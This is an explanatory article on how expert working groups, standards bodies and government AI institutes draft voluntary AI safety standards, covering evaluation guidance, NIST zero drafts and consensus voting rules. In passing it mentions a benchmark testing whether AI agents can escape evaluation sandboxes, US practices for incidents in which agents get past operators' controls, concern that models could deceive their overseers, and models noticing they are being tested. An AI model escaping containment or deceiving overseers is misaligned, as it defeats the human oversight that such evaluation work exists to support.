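# Expert working groups and voluntary standards for AI safety

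## What is a voluntary AI safety standard, and who writes one?

A voluntary AI safety standard is a document of agreed rules or guidance on how to build, test or manage AI systems safely, which nobody is legally required to follow. These standards are written by expert working groups, which are groups of specialists convened by an organisation to draft a shared text on a defined technical question, usually over several rounds of comment. Members may work for AI developers, government agencies, universities or civil society organisations. Their documents range from a few pages of advice to a formal specification.

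Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, have made this work urgent and difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. A group drafting a standard for these models is therefore often trying to write down agreement on matters that researchers still dispute.

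### What counts as a standard

Professionals use the word "standard" narrowly, to mean a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The Croatian standards body HZN publishes this definition, which the two main international organisations, ISO and IEC, also use. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained, unresolved opposition on important points, and it does not require unanimity. According to a note to the definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which is difficult in a young field.

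A guide from ISO (1976), since superseded, distinguished a standard from a technical specification. A technical specification lays down the characteristics of a product or service, such as its quality, performance or safety, and may include terminology and test methods. It becomes a standard when it is also available to the public and has the general approval of the parties it affects and the approval of a recognised body. A technical specification and a standard could therefore have identical text and differ in who agreed to them.

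Much of what people call an AI safety standard is strictly a best practice document, meaning guidance that a group or agency publishes without a standards body's formal approval. The ordinary, wider sense of "voluntary standard" covers both these documents and formally approved standards.

### Five kinds, with an example of each

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, uses a taxonomy by the researchers Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann that sorts standards by purpose: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. A slightly different division is more useful for frontier models, because so much depends on how evaluators run a test and what they publish about it.

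A terminology standard defines words. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, provides a glossary of AI terms so that other committees can write rules without first arguing over vocabulary.

Management process standards cover how an organisation that builds or uses AI assigns responsibility, looks for risks, decides which ones to accept, and reviews those decisions. The main AI examples are ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, both from 2023. Ziosi and colleagues point out that both deal primarily with narrow AI systems. The standards fit general-purpose models poorly from the first step, because established safety practice begins by making a product's intended use explicit. A general-purpose model has many uses, some of which its developer never intended, and methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. With any standard of this kind, a company can also follow every step of a sound process and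 still release a dangerous model.

A method standard describes how to run an evaluation, which is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, but does not specify the test's questions. ISO and IEC have published documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. For frontier models, the nearest equivalents are best practice documents, especially AI 800-2 from NIST, the US standards agency. The international network of government AI institutes based its first guidance on AI 800-2 in July 2026.

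A reporting standard specifies what a published evaluation must disclose. No settled standard exists for frontier models, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute has sketched what one might contain. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian post. Evaluators would state the purpose and method of a test as openly as possible, but hold back details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful tricks for defeating a model's safeguards.

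Performance thresholds set a level that a system must reach or must not exceed. They are common in product safety but nearly absent from AI standards. The closest thing is the capability threshold in developers' own safety policies, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in METR's original survey of August 2024 used such thresholds. But each company writes its own policy and can change it alone, so these policies are not standards in either sense.

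Formal standards are thus most developed for vocabulary and organisational procedure. The most pressing safety questions concern how to test frontier models, how to disclose the results and how much capability is too much, but the available texts on these subjects have a lower status than formal standards. This is partly because of the order in which standards organisations have taken up their work. The 2024 policy brief found that they had concentrated on terminology and had only recently begun to move to process and management.

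### How a standard differs from a benchmark and from a regulation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, SandboxEscapeBench, listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* for March 2026, tests whether AI agents can break out of the sealed computing environments in which evaluators run them. One team can publish a benchmark on its own, but a method standard needs the agreement of others. Such a standard applies across benchmarks and can cover how to choose one, how much computing to allow the model, and how to score the answers.

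Often the only difference between a regulation and a voluntary standard is that the regulation is legally binding. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents get past their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but developers can ignore them without breaking the law. New York's RAISE Act also covers incident reporting, but it legally requires developers to meet a deadline, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives as 72 hours.

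### From open question to law

Legislators can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it in a statute. Many people in the field picture this happening in steps. Specialists first list the open questions, and a group publishes best practice on those it can answer. Someone then turns the practice into a technical specification, a standards body adopts a formal standard, and finally a law refers to it. More people have to agree at each step, and the text becomes harder to change.

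In November 2026, critics disputed how much access OpenAI was giving independent evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that they would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. When OpenAI announced its "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations, critics said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to share what it learned to help establish best practices. Both sides may be right. Without an agreed description of what an embedded assessor can see, outsiders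 have little besides Altman's phrase to measure the programme against.

The UK government's work on the cyber security of AI is further along. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (2024) opened a draft code to comment for twelve weeks, until 9 August, and stated that the government intended to develop a global standard from it. The government justified a separate code on the grounds that AI faces risks that ordinary software does not, such as data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. It then added a principle on how to transfer or decommission a model at the end of a system's life, and widened the list of groups the code addresses. It published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January.

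The government then took the text to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* identifies the ETSI document that follows the code as Technical Specification (TS) 104 223. The guide also mentions certification programmes as a possible later use.

A text may never move on to the next stage. In a 2024 plan, summarised in the policy brief on safety institutes, NIST listed interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the topics that needed more basic science before anyone could standardise them. Such topics remain open questions until the science is settled. The same plan listed incident response as ready for standardisation, but two years later the American agencies' practices on it are still guidance. Other texts are not meant to advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from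 the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes itself as a snapshot of current practice. A formal standard can also remain voluntary indefinitely if no legislator ever cites it.

A law can also come before the standards. The European Union passed its AI Act and left the detailed standards to be written later, with a Code of Practice for general-purpose models to serve in the meantime.

### The British statement of October 2026

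The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, is a clear example of a government body choosing the incremental route. The UK set up the institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its statement followed the Prime Minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute says capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, particularly as risks now emerge during development, before release. It wants to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

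The institute could hardly have mandated them, since it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The companies' cooperation also depends on the US government. In September the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days. This matters for standards as well as for safety testing, because an institute that loses access to the newest models has a much weaker claim to advise on how to test them.

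The British government was also pursuing legislation alongside voluntary best practice, with each addressing different parts of the problem. On the day of the statement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a cyber security bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

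### Who convenes the groups

Formal standards bodies have the oldest procedures. ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in which national delegations have equal votes. The two organisations fund themselves partly by selling the finished standards, most of which are not free to read. In Europe, a similar committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes the standards meant to support the AI Act.

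Government institutes are newer, and unlike most standards committees they test frontier models themselves. The most important besides the British institute is CAISSI, the AI testing centre inside NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and took its present name in autumn 2026. The institutes' official status gives their guidance some authority even when it has no legal force.

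Industry groups draw on the people who build the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, publishes short briefs and technical reports on practices its members share. It has the best access to what companies actually do, but its members also have a stake in how demanding these publications are.

Open consortia admit a wider range of organisations and often draft in public working groups, as MLCommons does with its benchmarks. The types also overlap. For example, NIST runs its own consortium, and a task group there on monitoring and containing AI agents commented on the October incident practices.

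### Why write standards before there is a law?

The case for starting early with voluntary standards is that the science of measuring AI safety is still developing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls it relatively immature. For example, standard evaluations cap how much computing an AI agent may use, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes both the capability it measures and how fast the frontier appears to move. If a legislature had written the old cap into a statute, it would have needed to pass an amending act to change it, whereas a working group can publish a new version of its standard.

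Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives the fullest argument of this kind. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risk, so companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong, and revising it. But he warns that premature pressure to follow voluntary standards could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. His argument supports writing standards early much more strongly than it supports making everyone comply with them early, and it depends on someone revising them.

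One fear among critics is that legislators will delay binding rules while a voluntary standard is in place. The UK government's *Government response on cyber security for AI*, which introduced the voluntary cyber security code, repeated a manifesto promise to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described an institute that could not compel anyone to hand over a model. This sequence is consistent with the fear, but it does not show that the code delayed legislation, because governments have many other reasons to postpone a bill.

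The other fear is that voluntary texts will replace law altogether, which some people would welcome. In autumn 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a joint commitment to internal controls and external audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises it for avoiding government licensing and letting developers choose their auditors, but questions how long such an arrangement can last. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways round them, and that no outside standard existed to stop them.

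ARI wants enforceable federal rules, but its evidence concerns promises that companies wrote for themselves. A company cannot quietly edit a standard that it agreed on with its competitors and a government agency, but it can still stop following it. RAND cites competitive pressure as one reason to doubt that self-regulation will be adequate, and also warns that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms.

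Some proposals for voluntary standards try to plan for a later requirement. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body to which laboratories would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. He said this step could later become mandatory, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. This would answer the objection about delay only if someone also decided when the requirement would begin.

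## How does a working group turn open questions into an agreed text?

Most working groups follow the same steps, and much of the work is deciding what to leave out. They choose a topic that is mature enough, decide what the document will cover, write a draft, collect and answer comments, and then revise and publish.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took about seven months to complete these steps, from a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 to a finished document in July 2026. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first guidance, *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluation of large language models, in which software scores the answers, often with the help of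 another language model. The document is not a formal standard.

### Choosing a topic that is ready

CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was then called, hosted the San Diego meeting alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the members met people from industry and other technical organisations to identify best practices and bring up open questions in automated evaluation. In February 2026 the Network published two lists, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, which coordinated the Network in 2026.)

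The first list has eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

- state what a test is for before they run it
- disclose their methods, so that others can repeat the work
- match the way they prompt and configure the model to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the headline findings understandable to non-specialists
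- take steps to make results robust and generalisable, including estimates of uncertainty
- consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

The other list has five open questions. Does an evaluation need a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm? What should evaluators prioritise when money and time are short? Which details should they share or withhold? How flexible should report templates be? How should evaluators test whole AI systems, which add software and safeguards to a model?

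Few evaluators would object to anything on the first list, though NIST called even that consensus "preliminary". The questions on the second list are harder because every answer leaves somebody worse off. Sorting questions into these two lists is a rough test of how mature a topic is. NIST uses more explicit criteria in its project to speed up AI standards, where it looks for topics that have clear boundaries, are mature enough to standardise and do not duplicate existing standards work.

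Individual members then addressed most of the open questions in separate posts. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems. The French institute, INESIA, wrote about priorities. The AI Security Institute reports that INESIA advised evaluators to first establish which decision their results will inform and to begin with lightweight tests. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office wrote a post that the Canadian institute cites on the opportunities and risks an evaluation addresses. An institute can take a position in its own post without committing the other members to it, which gives the group a definite position to discuss with little political risk.

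*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), shows how a broad question can become a proposal that a group could adopt. It proposes that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The amount of detail would depend on the reader. The public would receive enough to understand the findings, trusted bodies such as governments could receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full account of a vulnerability to fix it.

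Evaluators should keep some test questions private, because developers may otherwise train models on them, but according to the post, evaluators still disagree about how many. No separate post covers report templates. ISED comments only that templates are useful and must stay flexible, so that question is about as open as it was after San Diego.

### Fixing the scope

The Network limited its first document to existing automated evaluations. It wrote for third-party evaluators, who assess other organisations' models for businesses and governments, and it expects automated tests to be among the first that a new evaluator runs. The guidance mostly covers capability tests, which are multiple-choice or open-ended and measure how well a model performs certain tasks.

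The exclusions are extensive:

| Left out | What it would show | Other guidance the Network recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Agent evaluations | How well a model carries out long tasks with tools | NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two research papers |
| Safeguard testing | Whether an attacker can get round a model's protections | None |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | None |
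| Human uplift studies | How much a model improves a person's ability to do something, compared with, say, an internet search | RAND's suggestions for rigorous evaluations |
| Expert capability assessments | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level | None |

The Network also excluded the design of new tests, the emerging field of open-world evaluations, and the interpretation of results.

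This narrower scope let the members write down practices that several of them already used, and be fairly specific about them. A document that also covered propensity tests and uplift studies would probably have stayed as general as the February list, because the methods for those are less settled. For a new evaluation company that wants to know how to choose a test, run it and keep its records, a detailed text on one kind of test is more useful than general advice on six kinds.

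The Network's omissions mainly affect judgements about frontier risk. Governments worry that a model could carry out a cyber attack on its own, that it could help an inexperienced person make a biological weapon, that its safeguards could fail, and that it could deceive the people in charge of it. The direct tests for these risks are agent evaluations, uplift studies, safeguard tests and propensity tests, and the Network left out all four. A high score on a written virology exam, for example, shows that a model has potentially dangerous knowledge, but not whether a novice using the model would get further in a laboratory than a novice using a search engine.

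The International Network recognises part of this problem, warning that automated scoring pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score and may lead them to measure a convenient substitute for what they care about. The missing guidance on interpretation may matter even more, because two evaluators could follow the existing guidance exactly, get the same score, and disagree about whether it is alarming.

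The Network notes that its practices also apply to many agent evaluations, and an evaluator needs full logs and checks for cheating whatever the test. Automated tests can also serve as a first screen. If a model performs badly even after a serious effort to bring out its abilities, the evaluator may be able to skip an expensive study with human participants. The narrow scope is therefore a defensible starting point. However, compliance with the guidance is not evidence that a frontier model is safe, and the Network does not claim that it is. The AI Security Institute says the next round of work is supposed to concentrate on agents.

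### Producing a first text

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to it for detail at many points. Its bibliography lists AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, so NIST could still change the text when the members used it.

Even these closely related documents use different terms. The International Network uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". The Network also calls a single set of test tasks an "evaluation", and notes in a footnote that others often call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The members added a list of definitions to deal with the problem, as groups often do when they cannot change the terms others use.

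Much of the rest came from the February principles. The one about clear objectives reappears almost word for word, followed by instructions to decide why you are testing, define what you want to measure, and check that the test measures it. The general call for quality assurance became advice to start with small trial runs, read transcripts of failed attempts, and check whether models found the answers online.

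The July text omits other principles. It has no practice on testing across languages and cultures, or on making headline findings understandable to non-specialists. The decision to leave out interpretation may explain the lack of a practice on headline findings. It explains the lack of one on languages and cultures less well, since an evaluator who chooses among existing tests also chooses the language of the test.

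The members wrote that three questions were open because they had no answer to them: which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and how to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested when the model does not mention this. This is a sensible way to draft in a young field, since waiting for all three answers might mean never publishing, and leaving the questions out would give readers too much confidence in the text.

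### What "shall", "should" and "may" mean

Standards bodies give a few ordinary verbs fixed meanings. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft that follows the conventions of ISO and IEC, define them as follows:

- "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to conform to the document has to meet.
- "Should" marks a recommendation, which a user can disregard and still conform.
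- "May" gives permission.
- "Can" states that something is possible.

In a voluntary standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to truthfully say it conforms. The word creates no legal duty, but other people can check whether the company's claim is true.

The choice of verb can matter more than the amount of text on a subject. The NIST draft contains a basic template, with eight main fields, for describing an AI model to the public. Only the field that identifies the model is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six, including training and evaluation, are optional. A developer could therefore publish a conforming document without any test results. A more detailed version of the template raises evaluation to "recommended", but a developer could still leave it out. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that whoever runs a certification scheme can turn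 such a recommendation into a requirement, so the obligations could become stricter later without a new edition of the text.

The Network used "should" for almost every instruction, and often the weaker "should consider". This wording suits a document that sets no conditions for conformity, but it also makes it hard to tell whether an evaluator has followed the instructions. For example, the Network wrote that evaluators should report results with "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as a confidence interval, but two reasonable reviewers could disagree about what is appropriate.

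ISED gives an example that helps to make this more exact. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. This is a range of plausible scores for the model on similar questions. A rival that scores 87 may be no better. A working group could turn the principle into a clause such as:

> For every success rate in the report, the evaluator shall state the number of test questions, the 95% confidence interval and the formula used to calculate it. If the evaluator ran the test more than once, the evaluator should also state how much the score varied between runs. The evaluator may put the calculations in an annex.

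A reviewer can now check whether each percentage in the report comes with the three items. The formula is worth requiring because two honest reports of the same result could give different intervals if they used different formulas. The Canadian figures match the Wilson formula, while the simplest textbook formula gives 76% to 90% for the same result.

The stricter wording also has drawbacks. For a test with only five long tasks, the interval would be so wide that readers would learn very little from it. An evaluator could also meet the requirement with a bad test, because this kind of confidence interval reflects the limited number of questions, not whether they are the right ones. Groups often keep a word like "appropriate" because they foresee such cases, or because their members could not agree on anything firmer. A reader usually cannot tell which from the text alone.

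### Collecting and answering comments

Comments that propose new wording help drafters most. NIST asks for replacement text where possible and provides a form for it, but also accepts marked-up documents, lists and letters. It puts submissions on the public record and asks people who used an AI assistant to say so and to make sure the comment draws on real experience.

Formal committees commonly answer comments in a table with a row for each one, showing the passage it concerns, the proposed change and the group's decision. People whose suggestion was rejected can see that somebody considered it, and members who join later can find out why a sentence reads as it does. The body's rules for consensus determine whether an unresolved objection can stop the text.

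The Network's procedure was less formal, at least in public. Its announcements describe meetings in San Diego and Seoul, where industry attended both and civil society organisations attended the second, but mention no public draft or comment period. The public could influence the text indirectly, because NIST had opened AI 800-2 to comment. This procedure probably saved time, but it also means that outsiders cannot look up why the principle on languages and cultures led to no practice.

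The members completed the guidance to coincide with their July meeting in Seoul, held alongside another machine learning conference. Governments then presented it to their own audiences. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), dated 24 July, is a one-page summary that lists the recommended practices and then the exclusions.

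### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying a different arrangement in its "zero drafts" pilot project, announced in March 2025. The agency writes a detailed draft standard from public input and then hands it to a standards body. NIST started the project because people kept asking for AI standards sooner and for a much wider range of people to help write them. Those requests are difficult to meet together because a committee that admits more people usually has more disagreements to settle.

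NIST's solution is to hear from most of those people before the formal process begins. It proposes topics and asks which ones matter most, publishes an outline of each chosen topic, collects comments, writes a full draft, and revises it after further comments. People can take part by email without joining a committee. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists NIST's AI consortium, a coordination group on AI standards, and listening sessions organised by outside bodies as sources of input.

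The finished draft goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If both INCITS/AI and SC 42 accept it as a project, the ordinary consensus procedure begins and other countries can rewrite the text. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that. In its *Outline* (2025) for one of the drafts, NIST expected to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. In July 2026, Amironesei and Dunietz wrote that NIST would contribute heavily to the later work, but as one of many contributors.

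The Network's members published guidance under their own authority, and evaluators could use it at once. A zero draft, by contrast, is a proposal whose value depends on what a committee does with it. The international committee still has to reach its own consensus, but it starts with a full text and a record of feedback on it.

NIST began with four possible topics and chose two. The pair it set aside were a map of the concepts and terms for AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. The chosen topics have moved at different speeds:

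| Pilot topic | Outline | Full draft | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation of AI datasets and models | September 2025 | July 2026 | Comments closed on 16 September; NIST expected the next revision might be the last |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | July 2025 | None listed by 30 July 2026 | Still an outline at NIST's last update |

The documentation draft was the pilot's first full text, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). It appeared 16 months after NIST announced the project. Neither topic had reached a standards body by the end of July, so nobody yet knows whether a zero draft shortens the formal stage.

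NIST released the testing outline first, on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). It proposed a general framework and left specific methods to an appendix because it thought the field was changing too fast to standardise them. Much of the outline defines terms. For example, verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A company could understand these terms and still not know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

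### What the commenters objected to

Several commenters wanted the testing outline to go further. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum contrasts such a model with a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The program accepts one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so its testers know roughly what could go wrong, while testers of a general-purpose model cannot list its abilities and risks in advance. The Forum also wanted NIST to explain marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Marginal risk can be a fair measure of harm, but it depends heavily on the choice of comparison, since a risky model can look acceptable when its competitors are just as risky.

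Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, wanted red teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker, to be central to the standard rather than an optional appendix. He also asked for more on AI agents and on monitoring after release. The Network later left both red teaming and agent evaluations out of its guidance. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models, approved of NIST's decision not to prescribe methods but objected that the outline presented one tradition of testing as if it covered all of AI evaluation. It also wanted rules for detecting test questions that had leaked into training data and for retiring benchmarks that had become too easy. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, wrote in *Leadership Conference Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard* (2025) that AI standards need ways to address and avoid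 harm.

The commenters disagreed about how much the documentation should include. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, thought the outline asked for too much. It argued that detailed accounts of data and training would expose trade secrets, could help attackers, and would mean little to the public. It recommended separate levels of information for regulators, business customers and everyone else, and said that even the EU's rules let developers describe private datasets in general terms. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, wanted more and objected that NIST had left out whole AI systems, although many of the most serious risks come from how their parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

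The business side has more reason to be pleased with the July draft, because most of the basic fields are optional and the text advises developers to omit proprietary information. The draft does not credit any commenter with these choices, so the Alliance's letter may or may not have prompted them. Yet Amironesei and Dunietz advise AI developers who consult their audiences that publishing the input they received, and how they acted on it, can build trust. NIST would do well to follow the same advice when it issues the final version.

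NIST did give its reasons for excluding systems. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) explains that researchers and companies have studied and tried out system documentation less thoroughly, and calls it a natural extension for later. The advocacy group replied that it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. The July draft kept the exclusion, but invited anyone who disagreed to propose a way of including some parts of a system without documenting all of them. This is a fair answer to a commenter, because it states what would change the drafters' minds. But people who use AI products interact with complete systems, and the draft treats a model as only its architecture and parameters, without the filters that a developer may place around it.

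## When does a group count as having reached consensus?

Whether a group has reached consensus depends on its decision rule, and a clause can pass under one rule but fail under another even when members' opinions are the same. ISO and IEC, for example, count the votes of national standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes technical standards for the internet, checks whether any objection remains unanswered. Delphi panels collect anonymous ratings from experts over several rounds. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which comes from medicine, also uses ratings but adds a numerical test for disagreement.

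Suppose nine members of a working group rate, from 1 (reject) to 9 (accept), a clause that would require evaluators to publish a confidence interval with every score. Their ratings are 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If 7 to 9 counts as yes and 1 to 3 as no, six members are in favour and three are against.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC ballot on an International Standard | Blocked | A third of the votes are negative, and the limit is a quarter |
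| ISO/IEC ballot on a Technical Specification | Passes | Two-thirds in favour is enough |
| IETF rough consensus | Needs more information | The ratings do not show whether the group answered the objections |
| Delphi panel | Depends on the threshold; no consensus at 75% | 67% of members gave a 7 or higher |
| RAND/UCLA method, usual test | "Uncertain", so not adopted | At least three ratings at each end of the scale count as disagreement |
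| RAND/UCLA method, later test | Passes | The ratings lean far enough towards one end |

### Votes in ISO and IEC

Under Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the test for agreement changes as a draft advances. A working group of experts writes the first version and operates by consensus. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but they act in a personal capacity. The draft then goes to a committee whose participating members are the national bodies. The chair judges whether those members have reached consensus, in particular by checking for sustained opposition.

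An objection counts as "sustained opposition" if somebody expressed it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the affected interests maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets these criteria. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the opposition and carry on, because it is "not akin to a right to veto", and the objectors can appeal.

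If the chair doubts that a revised draft has consensus, approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote may be enough to move it forward. Six out of nine is exactly two-thirds, so the clause could leave the committee and then fail the next ballot with the same support.

That ballot, called the enquiry, lasts 12 weeks. National bodies vote on the whole draft, so suppose that nine vote and each bases its vote on this clause. The draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. A result of six to three meets the two-thirds condition but exceeds the limit on negative votes. The same thresholds apply if the draft goes to a final vote.

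The two-thirds condition counts only the committee's participating members, while the one-quarter limit on negative votes covers every national body that votes. Suppose the nine participating members split five to four in favour and eleven other bodies all vote yes. Only 20% of the votes are negative, but the draft still fails because just 56% of the participating members support it. The two-thirds condition stops countries that did not work on a draft from getting it approved without enough support from those that did.

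ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. If one of the three objecting bodies abstained or gave no technical reasons, the result would be six to two, and the draft would pass with exactly a quarter of the votes negative. A body also cannot vote yes on the condition that the committee changes the text, so it has to decide whether a change matters enough to vote no.

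Each national body has one vote, however many experts it sends. Suppose six of a group's nine experts support a draft, three object, and every national body follows its experts. If the objectors came from one country and the supporters from six others, the draft would pass by six to one. If the supporters came from two countries and the objectors from three others, it would lose by three to two. A national body can also disagree with its own experts.

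A committee whose draft fails can revise it, cancel it or turn it into a Technical Specification, which is meant for subjects that are still developing. A Technical Specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so a vote of six to three is enough. A Publicly Available Specification, which committees can use when the market urgently needs a document, needs a simple majority. Anyone who relies on an ISO/IEC document should check its type, because either kind of specification can include a clause despite opposition that would keep it out of an International Standard.

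### Rough consensus in the IETF

The IETF could not easily hold such ballots because it has participants but no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains what its chairs should do instead. The IETF community agreed to the document as a statement of principles, but the document changes no procedures, and Resnick admits that many current IETF practices are inconsistent with it.

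A chair who follows these principles asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. People who would have preferred something else but find the proposal acceptable count as agreeing. If somebody raises a technical problem, the group has to consider and answer it, but does not have to change the text. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still dissatisfied, but must give that person a reasoned explanation, and the objector can appeal.

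Resnick uses two extreme cases to show why chairs should not judge consensus by counting people. In one, 100 people declare a protocol ready while a few others warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, the group has no consensus. In the other, a handful of active experts have already answered a colleague's objection, and the colleague recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company, to repeat it. If the recruits have no new information when the chair asks for it, the chair can still declare rough consensus against them. This makes it hard for a company to win by sending many employees to join a group.

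An IETF chair would use the nine ratings only to decide where to start the conversation. Suppose the three objectors say that on a test with five long tasks, the confidence interval would be too wide to be useful. If the others ignore this objection, the clause is blocked, and would be even if only one person had raised it. If they reply that a wide interval accurately reflects how little five tasks can show, the chair could reasonably let the clause through. If the objectors just prefer a different formula but could accept this one, the group already has consensus.

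Resnick also warns against two kinds of false agreement. In a capitulation, people who still see a serious problem get tired of arguing and give up. In horse-trading, two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, so the final text contains both problems. Either could produce a vote of nine to none. The IETF's approach guards against them better than voting does, but it relies heavily on the chair's technical judgement. That judgement is hard to make in AI safety, where researchers still dispute what counts as a good answer. Even so, the EU relied on chairs more than the IETF does, letting independent chairs settle the wording of its Code of Practice.

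IETF participants also believe in "running code", meaning that experience with working software should count for more than a theoretical design. Before adopting a clause, a group that writes testing standards could similarly ask several evaluators to try it on real models.

### Delphi panels

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts and policy decisions. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes four features of the classical version: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical summary. Experts answer questions separately and explain their answers. The organisers then show them how the whole panel answered, without names, and invite them to revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a forceful or eminent person to dominate,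 and lets people change their minds without losing face.

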